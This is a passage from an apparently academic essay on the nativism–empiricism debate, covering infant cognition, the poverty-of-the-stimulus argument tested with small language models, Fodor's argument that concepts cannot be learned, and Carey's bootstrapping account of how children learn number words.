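One of the best-known pieces of evidence for nativism is an experiment with five-month-old infants by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), which Cain describes in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*. The researchers showed the infants a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle until the infants were bored, then put a block in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped at the block, and sometimes, after someone had secretly removed the block, it swung all the way. The infants looked longer at the full swing, as if they expected the hidden block to still be there. If they had not yet had the experience to learn that objects persist out of sight, the expectation must be innate. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey take results like this as evidence for specialized systems that represent objects, agents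 and numbers. Spelke counts six such systems. In *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) consider that list too confining.

Empiricists can question both steps. By then infants have had five months of looking at things, and Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) reported that infants look longer at the full swing even without a block, perhaps because it involves more movement. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects more generally that a theory with one source of concepts is simpler than one with two. Cain points out that this argument is weak, because the rest of the body consists of specialized organs and spiders do not learn to spin webs.

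A better reply for the empiricist is that a specialized adult mind can develop from a general-purpose one. One region of the human brain responds more strongly to faces than to scenes, but Ritchie cites studies in which much the same region was more active in people with other kinds of visual expertise. The region may therefore be a general system for telling similar things apart, rather than one innately specialized for faces, and it may respond to faces because nearly everyone practices telling them apart.

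### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The most detailed version of this dispute concerns grammar. Chomsky argued that children end up knowing more about their language than the sentences they hear could teach them. If he is right, the rest of that knowledge comes from something they are born with.

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" by moving "is" to the front. A child might infer that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence, or to move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules give the same question when the sentence has only one "is", but they give different questions for "The dog that is barking is hungry." Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no adult would say. Moving the "is" of the main clause gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

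Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, sets out the general form of the argument. Applied to these questions, it runs as follows.

1. Children acquire the main-clause rule.
2. The questions they hear are nearly all simple ones, which fit both rules.
3. Children have general learning mechanisms, such as the ability to notice patterns and track how often words occur together.
4. Those mechanisms could not get from those questions to the main-clause rule.
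5. So some other innate factor leads children to it.
6. That factor is specific to language.
7. So children have innate equipment for language in particular.

The innate factor could be an inductive bias, or a limit on the hypothesis space that excludes rules based on counting words, rather than a piece of knowledge.

Children acquire the main-clause rule, though not at once. Crain and Nakayama (1987) prompted children to ask questions of this kind. Those under about four and a half got 38 percent right and older ones got 80 percent right, but none made the mistake of moving the first "is". Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) later found that children occasionally make this mistake.

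The claim about what children hear is less secure. By one count, fewer than 0.1 percent of the sentences adults address to children show which rule is correct. But a young child may hear 10 million words, or about 2 million sentences at an average of five words, and 0.1 percent of those would be 2,000. Whether that is too few depends on the learner. Dupre adds that the argument needs only one child who learns the rule without hearing such sentences.

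Some cases look harder for the empiricist because children learn that a sentence is impossible. Nobody turns "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into the question "What will Selim sell and his bike?" Adults rarely tell children that they can't say this, and not having heard a sentence does not prove that it is ungrammatical, since children have never heard most grammatical sentences.

Most of the disagreement is about whether general mechanisms could be enough, and whether anything else children need is specific to language. Chomsky thought that a general learner would choose the rule "move the first 'is'" because it is simpler, but which rule is simpler depends on what the learner can represent. For a learner who already groups words into phrases, "move the main 'is'" is a short instruction. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) let a statistical learner choose between grammars with and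 without nested phrases. Given adults' speech to a child, it chose nested phrases. It had no built-in preference for them, although the researchers had included both kinds of grammar in its hypothesis space.

### Why data alone never fix a generalization

Learners other than children can also have data that fit more than one rule. Suppose the mushrooms on an island differ only in cap color (red or brown), stem length (long or short) and gill color (white or dark). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds, each of which is either safe or poisonous. A forager has tested five kinds and knows whether each is safe. The other three could each be safe or poisonous, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways of classifying all the mushrooms fit what she has seen. Testing the same five kinds a thousand more times would not rule out any of these classifications.

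She could still guess from a pattern, such as red caps being poisonous. But if all eight answers are equally likely, each of her guesses about the three untested kinds is right in four of the eight, so on average she gets 1.5 out of 3, as she would by tossing a coin. A forager who makes the opposite guesses has the same average. David Wolpert (1996) proved a general version of this, one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. Averaged over every possible pattern, no learning method does better than any other on cases outside its training data.

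So when a learner generalizes well, it is because its inductive bias suits the patterns it meets. It may have acquired some of that bias in earlier learning, but the earliest learning also needs a bias, which must come from the endowment. This supports the claim, which empiricists already accept, that children bring something innate to grammar, but it gives no reason to think the bias is specific to language. The theorem also weights all possible patterns equally, and the vast majority of them look like random noise. In a more regular world, a general preference for simple rules could serve a learner well in many subjects.

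### What language models can learn from a child's share of words

Researchers can use language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, to test what a learner can do without built-in grammar. The largest models read far more than any child hears, so their success shows little about what a child could learn this way. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, a limit that is still more than a child hears by the age of five. The organizers reported that the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But the tests covered language ability broadly, so a model can do well on them without mastering the rare constructions in Chomsky's argument.

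In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on transcripts of speech to children. On questions like the one about the barking dog, both generalized more in line with the first-"is" rule than with the main-clause rule.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four constructions. They trained models on 10 to 100 million words of speech transcripts, stories and simple articles. From some of the collections, they removed every sentence that would directly settle the rule for one of the constructions. They showed each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often it gave the grammatical one the higher probability, with 50 percent expected from guessing.

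Besides embedded-clause questions, they tested three other constructions. "Islands" are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical. "Binding" governs whom a word like "herself" can refer to. The third construction is the contraction of "want to", which is allowed in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" The table gives scores for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and for a much simpler model that predicts each word from the four before it.

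| Percent correct, without the direct examples | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Four-word model, 10 million | Four-word model, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded-clause questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 45.3 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 77.4 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues stress that the transformers beat chance on all four. This means little for embedded-clause questions, because the four-word model did better without representing clauses. The islands and binding results are more impressive, and suggest that general learning can make real progress on rules that the training text never directly illustrates. Even at 100 million words, though, the transformers got only about three-quarters of the binding pairs right. Children reach about 90 percent on a different binding task by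 the age of six.

When Yang and colleagues restored the direct examples at their natural rate, scores on embedded-clause questions stayed between 53 and 55 percent, and at 100 million words they were no better than chance. GPT-2, a 2019 model of the same design trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 percent, and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on every construction. A general learner can therefore master these questions from text, but nobody has shown that it can do so from the amount of language a child receives.

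Yang and colleagues also tried giving small transformers biases that might help. They trained one on nested brackets before English, directed another's attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence, and made a third focus on nearby words at first. The grammatical guidance raised scores on embedded-clause questions and binding. Combining bracket training with the focus on nearby words helped with islands. No single bias helped consistently. These failures don't show that children need innate grammar, because children may have general mechanisms that nobody has yet built into a model.

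A transformer's success would not settle how children learn either, because a transformer has its own inductive biases. In earlier research that Yang and colleagues review, networks trained to turn statements into questions usually failed to find the main-clause rule. Networks trained to predict the next word did better, as did networks trained for much longer. The goal and length of training affect which rule a network finds, and children differ from transformers in both design and training.

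Models also skip part of the child's problem. They receive text already divided into words, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound, which the linguist Howard Lasnik considers the bigger step. Models can also go over the same text many times, word for word. Making the same mistakes as children would be better evidence that models share a mechanism with them. Transformers did worse on questions about "the man who the boy did see" than on those about "the man who did read the book", and children also find the first kind of clause harder. That is only weak evidence, since such clauses might be difficult for almost any learner.

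## The argument that no one can learn a richer set of concepts

The dispute over grammar is about which hypotheses a child starts with. Fodor made a more general claim, that learning can never add to the range of thoughts a learner can have. If he was right, a pupil could still surpass her teacher by combining her concepts in ways the teacher never tried, but she could not exceed the expressive power of the concepts she started with.

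### The debate at Royaumont

In October 1975 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget debated Chomsky for four days at Royaumont Abbey, near Paris. Piaget believed that children build their own intelligence in a fixed series of stages. In his view, a child reaches a more powerful stage, which includes the earlier one, by reorganizing what she can already do, as when repeated addition leads to multiplication. Chomsky objected that children's grammar comes from an innate faculty for language. Fodor argued that no one could reach a more powerful stage by learning. Piattelli Palmarini, who organized the meeting, recalls in *Reflections on Piaget* (2019) that most of the other participants were not ready for Fodor's argument.

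Fodor considered a pupil whose teacher shows her some objects, tells her which are examples of X, and leaves her to work out what X is. She can try out ideas she already has, such as "red" or "square", until one fits. That explains how she chooses a concept but not where she got it. Piaget's theory required her to arrive at a concept more powerful than any she had. She might hit on one by luck, but Fodor did not count a lucky guess as learning. To learn X, she would need something to guide her toward it, and Fodor thought that only X itself, which she did not yet have, could do that.

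His argument had five steps.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts she already has, or from combinations of them.
3. So she can learn only concepts that are equivalent to such combinations, and learning cannot increase expressive power.
4. Most concepts that people express with a single word are not combinations of simpler concepts.
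5. So people do not learn most of these concepts, which must be innate.

On this view, a child can learn "brown cow" by combining "brown" and "cow", but cannot learn "cow" itself. Fodor's evidence for step 4 was that attempts to define ordinary words keep failing. For example, "paint" cannot simply mean "cover with paint", because an explosion at a paint factory might cover bystanders with paint without painting them.

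Step 5 struck nearly everyone as absurd. It makes "carburetor" innate, along with nearly all of the more than 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary, as *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) points out. Fodor meant that experience can activate the concept but cannot create it, not that babies think about carburetors. Many people who found this incredible rejected step 4 and looked for definitions. But step 3 does not depend on step 4, so anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept that learning cannot increase expressive power, even if "carburetor" has a definition.

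### What "and" and "not" can express

A hypothetical machine illustrates a limit on expressive power. Its simplest thoughts are "lamp 1 is on", "lamp 2 is on" and so on, and its only other thoughts are combinations of these using "and" and "not". If A stands for "lamp 1 is on" and B for "lamp 2 is on", the machine can define several concepts that it lacks words for.

| Meaning | How the machine can build it |
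|---|---|
| A or B, or both | not (not A and not B) |
| If A, then B (as logicians use "if") | not (A and not B) |
| Exactly one of A and B | not (A and B) and not (not A and not B) |

Two lamps can be in 2 × 2 = 4 states. A sentence about them is either true or false in each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of true and false, and "and" and "not" are enough to express all of them. Three lamps have 8 states and therefore 2⁸ = 256 patterns, and the machine can express all of those too. Learning the word "or" would give it a useful abbreviation but would not let it express any new pattern.

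But no sentence the machine can build means "all the lamps are on". In a room with three lamps, it could use "lamp 1 is on and lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is on" instead. But if someone installs a fourth lamp and leaves it off, that sentence is still true, while "all the lamps are on" is false. Adding lamp 4 to the sentence only postpones the problem, because any sentence the machine can build names a limited number of lamps, and someone can always install one more.

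Testing hypotheses would not help the machine, because every hypothesis it could test would be a sentence of this kind. At Royaumont, Fodor made the same point about people. However often someone thinks "this A is a B", she cannot get to "all As are Bs" unless she already has the concept "all". The machine needs a new primitive, a concept not built from other concepts. "Some" would work as well as "all", since "all the lamps are on" means that it is not the case that some lamp is not on.

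### The 2008 version

In his book *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor decided his earlier conclusion had been too weak and argued that nobody can learn any concept, not even "brown cow". In *Learning Matters* (2011), Margolis and Laurence reconstruct the new argument as follows.

1. Nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses.
2. There is no other way to learn a concept.
3. So nobody can learn a concept.

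Fodor defended the first premise using the example of the concept "green or triangular". To learn it, a person would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. But she cannot consider that hypothesis without thinking of things as green or triangular, and if she can do that, she already has the concept. This is close to Meno's claim that nobody can look for what he already knows. Fodor's argument applies equally to simple and complex concepts, so he no longer had to show that most concepts expressed by single words lack parts.

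Fodor also stopped concluding that unlearned concepts must be innate. He suggested instead that a person learns a stereotype, such as what doorknobs typically look like, and that a biological process in the brain then produces the concept "doorknob". Margolis and Laurence reply that this is inconsistent. If people learn stereotypes by testing hypotheses, then by Fodor's reasoning they must already have had the stereotypes. If they learn them in some other way, they might learn concepts that way too.

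### Whether all learning tests hypotheses

Both versions assume that a person can learn a concept only by testing hypotheses, but many kinds of learning do not seem to work that way. Margolis and Laurence observe that people who memorize a phone number do not first guess it and then look for evidence. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Carey gives the example of an animal that becomes ill once after eating an unfamiliar food and avoids that food from then on.

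She also describes indigo buntings, songbirds that migrate at night by the stars. The earth's axis slowly shifts, so different stars mark north over thousands of years, and evolution could not build in the right one. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the center of rotation. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky rotated around a different point, the birds later used that point as north. They had learned where north was without comparing candidates.

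People may acquire some concepts just as directly. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time immediately forms the concept "black swan". A student can get the concept of validity from hearing that an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true.

Fodor's answer was that such cases are not learning. A person could also acquire a concept from brain surgery, a pill or a blow to the head, and nobody would say she had learned it. He thought learning was different because experience gives the learner evidence, and that only hypothesis testing uses evidence. Margolis and Laurence reply that a process can depend on information from the world without testing anything. Someone who sees a black swan acquires the concept "black swan" because of what she saw, and the function of perception is to extract such information. A blow to the head would produce the right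 concept only by chance. At a symposium recorded in Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), Fodor seemed to want a definition of learning before he would accept this. Margolis and Laurence admit that they have none, but they find the demand odd because Fodor himself thought that hardly any words have definitions.

Fodor's critics have the stronger argument here, since on his view even memorizing a phone number would not be learning. But "black swan" combines "black" and "swan", and the student already understood every word in the definition of validity. Such examples refute the 2008 claim that nobody learns any concept, but they do not show that learning can increase expressive power. *Fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post defending him, states the remaining claim more carefully, arguing that learning cannot expand the hypothesis space if "learning" means induction. His critics can accept this and look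 for learning that is not induction.

### Thinking a thought by chance

Other replies accept that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses but deny that this is circular. Margolis and Laurence imagine a dancer who misses a class and tries to work out a Scottish country dance by watching others. She corrects her idea of the sequence until only one move is missing, and then sees what that move is. She is now sure of the whole sequence but has not yet put it together in her mind, so she has confirmed the hypothesis before forming the complete concept. A less confident dancer might form the complete concept first and then check it. Margolis and Laurence say that she too can learn the concept, because learning takes time and can include both getting a concept and confirming that it is the right one.

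Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, grants Fodor more than this. He accepts that all concept learning is hypothesis testing and that a learner has to think a hypothesis before she can test it. But he denies that she must already have been *able* to think it. He gives the example of Cindy, who shakes a bag of 10,000 numbered balls and draws one at random, which happens to be number 58. She had no ability to draw that ball, and would almost certainly fail if asked to do it again. In the same way, a learner might think a thought by chance without having the ability to think it. This removes Fodor's reason for saying that she already had the concept, which was that she was able to use it in thought.

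This matters if people sometimes come up with hypotheses at random, as many cognitive scientists suspect they do. When there are too many hypotheses to check one by one, a learner can use a Monte Carlo method, which explores a random sample of them. Deigan describes a model by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) of how a child might develop a theory of magnets.

1. The child generates a theory at random, using a set of rules for constructing theories.
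2. She estimates how likely her observations would be if the theory were true.
3. She replaces a randomly chosen part of the theory with something else, which may include a new property.
4. If the new theory makes her observations more likely, she keeps it. If it makes them less likely, she usually goes back to the old one but sometimes keeps the new one. In a simple version, a theory that makes the observations a quarter as likely has a one-in-four chance of surviving.
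5. She repeats this many times and gradually becomes less willing to keep a worse theory, so she eventually settles on one.

Suppose a learner starts by dividing objects into magnets, which attract one another, and everything else. Paper clips do not fit, because magnets attract them but they do not attract each other. A random change to her theory adds a third kind of object that behaves this way. The new theory explains the paper clips, so she keeps it and revises it further. By the end she can think about things as magnetic whenever she needs to, which she could not do at the start, and the thought first came to her by luck.

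Fodor had already said at Royaumont that a lucky guess is not learning. Deigan answers that luck explains only how the idea first appeared. The child kept it because it explained what she had seen, and she would probably have dropped it otherwise.

A harder objection is that Cindy could not have drawn ball 58 unless it was already in the bag. Likewise, the child's hypothesis space must already have included a theory with magnetic objects. Ullman and his colleagues conceded that, in one sense, their learner has every concept it will need from the start. Deigan thinks they conceded too much, because the learner constructs each theory as it goes and needs no store of finished ones, just as an English speaker can produce a new sentence without having stored it.

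This answers the charge of circularity well, but it does not remove the limit on expressive power, because a random search can find only the hypotheses that its rules can generate. If the lamp machine combined "and", "not" and its lamp sentences at random forever, it would never produce a sentence that means "all the lamps are on". The child in the magnet model did better because her rules allowed her to add new properties.

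Deigan's reply also assumes that having a thought once isn't enough to let a person think it again, which nobody has established. Some learners might be able to think it again whether or not the evidence supports it. They would then have gained the concept by luck, before any testing.

### New concepts without definitions

Fodor's 1975 argument would fail if people could learn a concept that is not a combination of old ones. Many psychologists who rejected his nativism still thought this was impossible. Margolis and Laurence illustrate these psychologists' view with the psychologist Steven Pinker's comparison to an English typewriter, which can produce any number of sentences but no Hebrew letters. The disagreement is about whether learning can add new basic concepts or only combine existing ones.

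Seymour Papert, an AI researcher who worked with Piaget, described one possible case at Royaumont. A perceptron is a simple learning machine that adds up signals from many detectors. Each detector responds to only a small part of an image, yet the machine can distinguish one shape from several. Following the edge of a shape once around means turning through 360 degrees. If the machine adds up all the turns in the image, it gets 360 degrees for one shape and 1,080 for three, provided none has a hole. Nothing in its wiring stands for "connected". Papert concluded that the concept was neither innate nor learned, and that the machine had built it from local measurements.

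Chomsky and Fodor replied that a machine that always classifies connected shapes correctly has the concept "connected", even if it takes a great mathematician to see why. Papert agreed, but said that this global concept was still constructed from local ones. His machine shows how much a system can do with a few simple measurements and addition, but it does not show an increase in expressive power, because the total is a combination of angles it could already measure.

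Margolis and Laurence offer a better candidate, based on Fodor's own theory of meaning. On that theory, a mental symbol stands for zebras if zebras reliably activate it and if other things, such as a horse mistaken for a zebra, activate it only because zebras do. Someone who sees a zebra for the first time can store its shape and stripes and connect them to a new symbol. She also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, so she stops calling an animal a zebra when she learns it is really a horse. The stored appearance and this assumption keep the symbol tied to zebras, even though she has not defined "zebra" and may never be able to.

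Carey gives a similar account of a person who sees a kangaroo for the first time. The person is willing to revise any of her beliefs about kangaroos, even that they are a new kind of animal, since the one she saw might have been a mutant raccoon. So none of those beliefs can be the definition of "kangaroo". Carey concludes that the person's expressive power has increased, because she can now think about kangaroos and could not before.

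Fodor objected that this person learns some facts about an animal but does not learn the concept. Her beliefs about the animal cause her to have the concept, and they need not be true. The ancient Greeks could think about stars although they believed that stars were holes in the heavens. Someone might also acquire a theory by falling on her head, and get a concept from it without learning anything. Margolis and Laurence reply that Fodor has to show that people *never* learn concepts in this way, which a few strange cases cannot do.

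That reply works, but Fodor's defenders can raise another objection. Carey explains the new concept as "same basic level kind as that object", which looks like a combination of concepts the person already had, such as "same", "kind" and "that". The new symbol is convenient because the person can use it when no kangaroo is around, but it may still be an abbreviation, as "or" was for the lamp machine. Carey regards kangaroos as an easy case, since people already have a general idea of a kind of animal for the new concept to fit into. She regards number as the hard case because she thinks children have to construct that framework as well.

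*On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) suggests that richer structures might also emerge as the mind organizes itself, without anyone combining concepts. Fodor could accept this, because he claimed only that people do not acquire such structures by *learning*, and gaining a new ability through brain growth is no more learning than gaining one from a pill.

### Possessing a concept and having it available

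The philosopher Georges Rey (2014) argued that evidence about when children start to use a concept cannot show that their expressive power has increased. As Carey reports his argument, a concept is "manifest" if a person can use it in thinking now, and "possessed" if she has the potential to use it. Experiments show when concepts become manifest, but Rey held that expressive power depends on the concepts a person possesses, which may have been the same all along.

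Carey replies that the claim is empty in this sense. Anyone who now understands "quark" must once have had the potential to understand it, so even the most extreme empiricist would agree that she possessed the concept at birth. Having the potential to learn something is different from already having it in mind. A bunting nestling could learn any of a vast number of star patterns, but it does not have a list of them in its head.

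Whether learning can increase expressive power therefore depends on what "can express" means. Suppose the lamp machine acquires both "or" and "all".

| What the machine "can express" | Does "or" add anything? | Does "all" add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts it has already formed | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever it can define from the concepts available to it now | No | Yes |
| Whatever it could ever come to think | No | No |

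Fodor's claim is trivially true if the machine "can express" whatever it could ever come to think, because no learner can do what it has no potential to do. If the machine can express only the concepts it has already formed, the claim is easily refuted, since even an abbreviation would count as a new concept. The interesting claim is that nobody can learn a concept that she could not already define. According to Carey, Rey also went beyond the trivial claim by assuming that people either build their later concepts logically out of innate ones or have them from birth in some unusable form. She thinks that only research on what infants can do could support this assumption.

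Even with that evidence, it may be hard to say what counts as new. Suppose the lamp machine has a built-in routine that checks the lamps one by one until it finds one that is off. The routine works for any number of lamps, but the machine cannot use its results in a thought. If the machine then learns to attach a symbol to the result "none found", it has acquired "all". The symbol is a new primitive, since the machine could not have defined it using "and" and "not". Rey could answer that the routine already contained everything that makes "all" general.

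Carey suspects that infants' logic is "largely implicit, embodied in computations", and that children have to learn to use it in thought. She admits that she does not know what logic infants start with, and that the answer matters to her claim that learning to count increases a child's expressive power. Nobody can express arithmetic using only "and", "not" and the other connectives that join whole sentences. It is possible in a logic that also has "all" and "some", given the principle that two collections have the same number of members if their members can be paired off one to one. If infants turned out to have all of this in a form they could use, Carey says, she would back away from her claim.

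## How children may build new concepts: the case of number

Psychologists know a lot about how infants handle number before they have words, and what children can do once they count. If infants cannot represent an exact number such as seven, and children do not gain that ability just by getting older, then learning has given them a thought they could not have had before. Carey's account of how this happens is the most detailed reply to Fodor.

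### What infants start with

Newborns are sensitive to number, but only roughly. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (Spelke, 2017) describes an experiment in which some babies in a maternity hospital heard strings of four syllables and others heard strings of twelve, while pictures of four or twelve objects appeared in turn. The babies looked longer at the pictures in which the number of objects matched the number of syllables. Newborns could also tell 6 from 18, but not 4 from 8. By about six months, infants can tell 8 dots from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24, so their success depends on the ratio between the numbers.

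Psychologists call this ability the approximate number system, and adults have it too. Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, suggests trying to tap 28 times as fast as possible while thinking "the" with each tap to prevent counting. Over several tries people average 28 taps, but a single try may be anywhere from 14 to 40.

Infants also keep track of small numbers of individual objects, an ability called parallel individuation. In a study by Feigenson and Carey (2003), infants of 10 to 14 months watched someone hide objects in a box, then reached in to find them. When three objects had gone in, the infants searched until they had found three. When four had gone in, they did not keep searching even if they had found only one. The approximate system should easily distinguish four from one, so the infants were probably using something else. Carey thinks they hold one mental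 marker for each object and run out after three; most adults run out after four.

Language adds a distinction between one and more than one. By about two, children learning English can tell "a dog" from "dogs".

None of this is enough to represent exactly seven. The approximate system barely separates seven from eight, and it makes the step from 2 to 3 seem bigger than the step from 24 to 25. Parallel individuation can't track as many as seven objects. Even with three objects, it provides three markers but no symbol for "three", just as three coats in a hallway can match three guests without anyone writing down a number. The plural doesn't distinguish seven dogs from seventy.

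### The give-a-number task

Young two-year-olds can often recite the number words up to about ten, touching one object with each word. To find out what the words mean to a child, researchers show her a pile of toy fish and ask her to put two, three or six of them in a pond. The psychologist Karen Wynn used this task in the early 1990s and found that children pass through the same levels in the same order.

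| Level | Asked for one | Asked for two | Asked for three | Asked for six | Typical age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-knower | 1 | A handful | A handful | A handful | From about 2 |
| Two-knower | 1 | 2 | A handful | A handful | About 2½ to 3 |
| Three-knower | 1 | 2 | 3 | A handful | Some months later |
| Cardinal-principle knower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | About 3½ |

Some children also spend time as four-knowers. A one-knower stays at that level for six to nine months. When asked for "five" fish, she gives no more than when asked for "two". But she knows that the other number words have something to do with number. Wynn found that children who did not know what "four" meant still pointed to the picture with several balloons when asked for "four balloons", but not when asked for "blicket balloons".

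The last change is sudden. Children begin to give the right number for every word they can count to, rather than learning "five", "six" and "seven" over further months. They also correct their mistakes differently. If a child at this level is asked for four fish, gives five and then counts them, she takes one away. Children at earlier levels nearly always add more, even when they have just counted too many.

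### Bootstrapping step by step

The name "bootstrapping" comes from the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Carey kept it because many people have thought this kind of learning impossible too. For number, the process has four steps.

1. The child memorizes the count list as a string of words in a fixed order, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". She knows that "six" comes after "five", but neither word stands for a number yet. Carey calls such words placeholders.
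2. She learns "one" in much the way she learns "a". Months later she learns "two", as children in some languages learn a special noun ending for exactly two things, and later still "three". She links each word to a stored set of one, two or three markers, and applies it to objects that pair off with those markers.
3. She notices that two orderings run in parallel. Each step along the list from "one" to "two" to "three" goes with a set that has one more object in it.
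4. She concludes that the same is true of every word on the list, so that the next word always means one more. "Five" now means one more than four, which is one more than three.

The child has no stored set of seven markers, so in the fourth step "seven" gets its meaning from its place in the list. The child has the symbol first, and learns its relations to other symbols before it stands for anything. Carey hopes this account escapes Fodor's argument that a learner can test only hypotheses she can already express.

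Comparisons between languages support the second step. Chinese and Japanese nouns do not mark singular and plural, and children in China and Japan become one-knowers several months later than English-speaking children, though they learn to recite the number list just as early. In Russian, nouns take a different form after "two", "three" and "four" than after "five" to "ten". Russian one- and two-knowers hand over fewer objects when asked for "two", "three" or "four" than for "five" or more, although they do not know exactly what these words mean. Slovenian has an ending for exactly two things, and Das, Cheyette and colleagues report in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* that Slovenian children learn "two" early. These children do not understand counting correspondingly early, so grammar seems to help with the first few number words but not with this later step.

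Carey gave the approximate number system no part in these steps. She had found that children do not link words above "five" to rough amounts until about six months after they have worked out counting. Spelke cites contrary evidence from children who knew the first three number words but did not understand counting. Their brains responded when a word did not match the number of objects in a picture, and responded more strongly to larger mismatches. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), Carey accepts that some children know, before they understand counting, that later words mean larger numbers, but she points out that this would not tell them that each word means exactly one more than the last.

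### What children who can count still do not know

Researchers long treated success on the give-a-number task as proof that a child understood how counting works. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) gave other tests to children who had passed it. They asked whether six or nine is more, and whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine. They also showed the children groups of dots too briefly to count. According to Das and colleagues, many of the children could not answer these questions.

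These children may have the right rule but apply it very slowly. To compare six with nine, a child might count up from one to each number and give up partway. But some gaps in their knowledge last for years. Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2017) tested children aged four to seven and found that they did not understand that every number has a next one until about five and a half or six. This is roughly two years after most children learn to count out a set.

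Carey replies that children who pass the give-a-number task understand, at least implicitly, that moving one word along the list means adding one object, and that children who fail it do not. But she doubts that a three-year-old has any mental symbol for "the next number", and she expects the child to need many more episodes of bootstrapping. So the fourth step is a smaller achievement than it first appeared. A child of three and a half can hand over seven fish but may be unable to use "seven" in even the simplest arithmetic.

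### Whether children had the numbers already

Rochel Gelman and Charles Gallistel proposed in 1978 that children are born with the principles of counting. Gelman had found that young children will start a count from any item in a row, but object if someone skips an item or says the number words in the wrong order. If she and Gallistel are right, children spend months as one-knowers or two-knowers only because it is hard to work out which word goes with which number. The give-a-number task cannot rule this out, because a child who has the concept "two" but does not know the English word for it would also hand over a handful when asked for two.

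Carey answers that the approximate system cannot represent exactly one, so children could not use it to build the other numbers by adding one. Gelman, Gallistel and Alan Leslie later accepted this and suggested that an exact concept of one is also innate, which in principle would be enough to build the rest. Carey objects that much of Gelman's evidence comes from three-year-olds, many of whom can already count, and that researchers should group children by knower level instead of age.

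Spelke agrees with Carey that children learn the whole numbers, but she thinks they do it by learning to talk, not by learning to count. On her view, infants have one system that represents sets and their approximate sizes and others that represent objects as members of kinds. Other animals have these systems too, but only people have a language to combine them. A phrase like "two dogs" combines them because the noun picks out a kind of individual and the number word gives the size of a set of those individuals. Spelke also warns against defining the concept of number as an understanding of the count list. Children obviously learn the list, so that definition would rule out innate number concepts before any experiment.

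If language were enough, people whose language has no count list should still be able to represent large numbers exactly. Carey cites studies suggesting that the Pirahã and the Munduruku, two peoples of the Amazon, cannot. Other researchers dispute the reports about the Pirahã, and Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã adults could match a large collection exactly. But the adults could have done that by laying down one object for each object they saw, without representing how many there were. This evidence favors Carey, though it comes from very few groups.

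Fodor could accept Spelke's account more easily than Carey's. Spelke (2011) posed the choice in the title of a commentary, *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* If grammar only combines concepts that children already have, then "seven" is a new combination, like "brown cow", and children gain no expressive power.

### Whether bootstrapping explains or only describes

In the third of Carey's steps, the child "notices" a parallel between the number words and the sets. But to notice that each set has one more object than the last, the child apparently has to be able to think "one more", which critics suspect is the concept she is supposed to be learning.

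The philosopher Jacob Beck (2017) tried to explain the step without assuming this. He argued that a learner can follow rules for using a symbol before she knows what it means. For example, a physics student learns that force equals mass times acceleration before she understands "mass", and the equation limits what the word could mean. Some rules, like this one, come from other people, and others are innate. A child learning to count says the number words in a fixed order, one for each object. She can follow these rules without a concept of number, and they help determine what the words come to mean for her.

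Beck's proposal makes the process less mysterious, but it does not explain how a rule for using a word becomes a meaning. Two-year-olds already recite the number words in order while touching one object at a time, but they take another year and a half to understand what they are doing. Since children follow the rules for so long without understanding, the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

Hybrid bootstrapping, a 2024 proposal, describes the middle of the process as a repeated cycle. The learner builds a mental model that mixes parts of an old system with parts of a new one, draws conclusions from it, compares them with what she observes, and revises the model. The idea comes from Nancy Nersessian's study of how the physicist James Clerk Maxwell arrived at the concept of the electromagnetic field. Maxwell first imagined whirlpools in a fluid. He could not explain how they affected one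 another, so he added small wheels between them, and later he made the whirlpools elastic to account for static electricity. Each knower level would likewise result from one turn of the cycle. This describes children's progress in more detail, but it still doesn't explain how the child draws the analogy between the next word and the next set in the last turn.

### A count list that loops back

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue that even a child who concludes that the next word always means one more would not have arrived at the whole numbers. They imagine twins who can both recite as far as "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and draw the same conclusion about the rest. One twin's list continues with "ten" and "eleven", while the other's starts again from the beginning, as the days of the week do.

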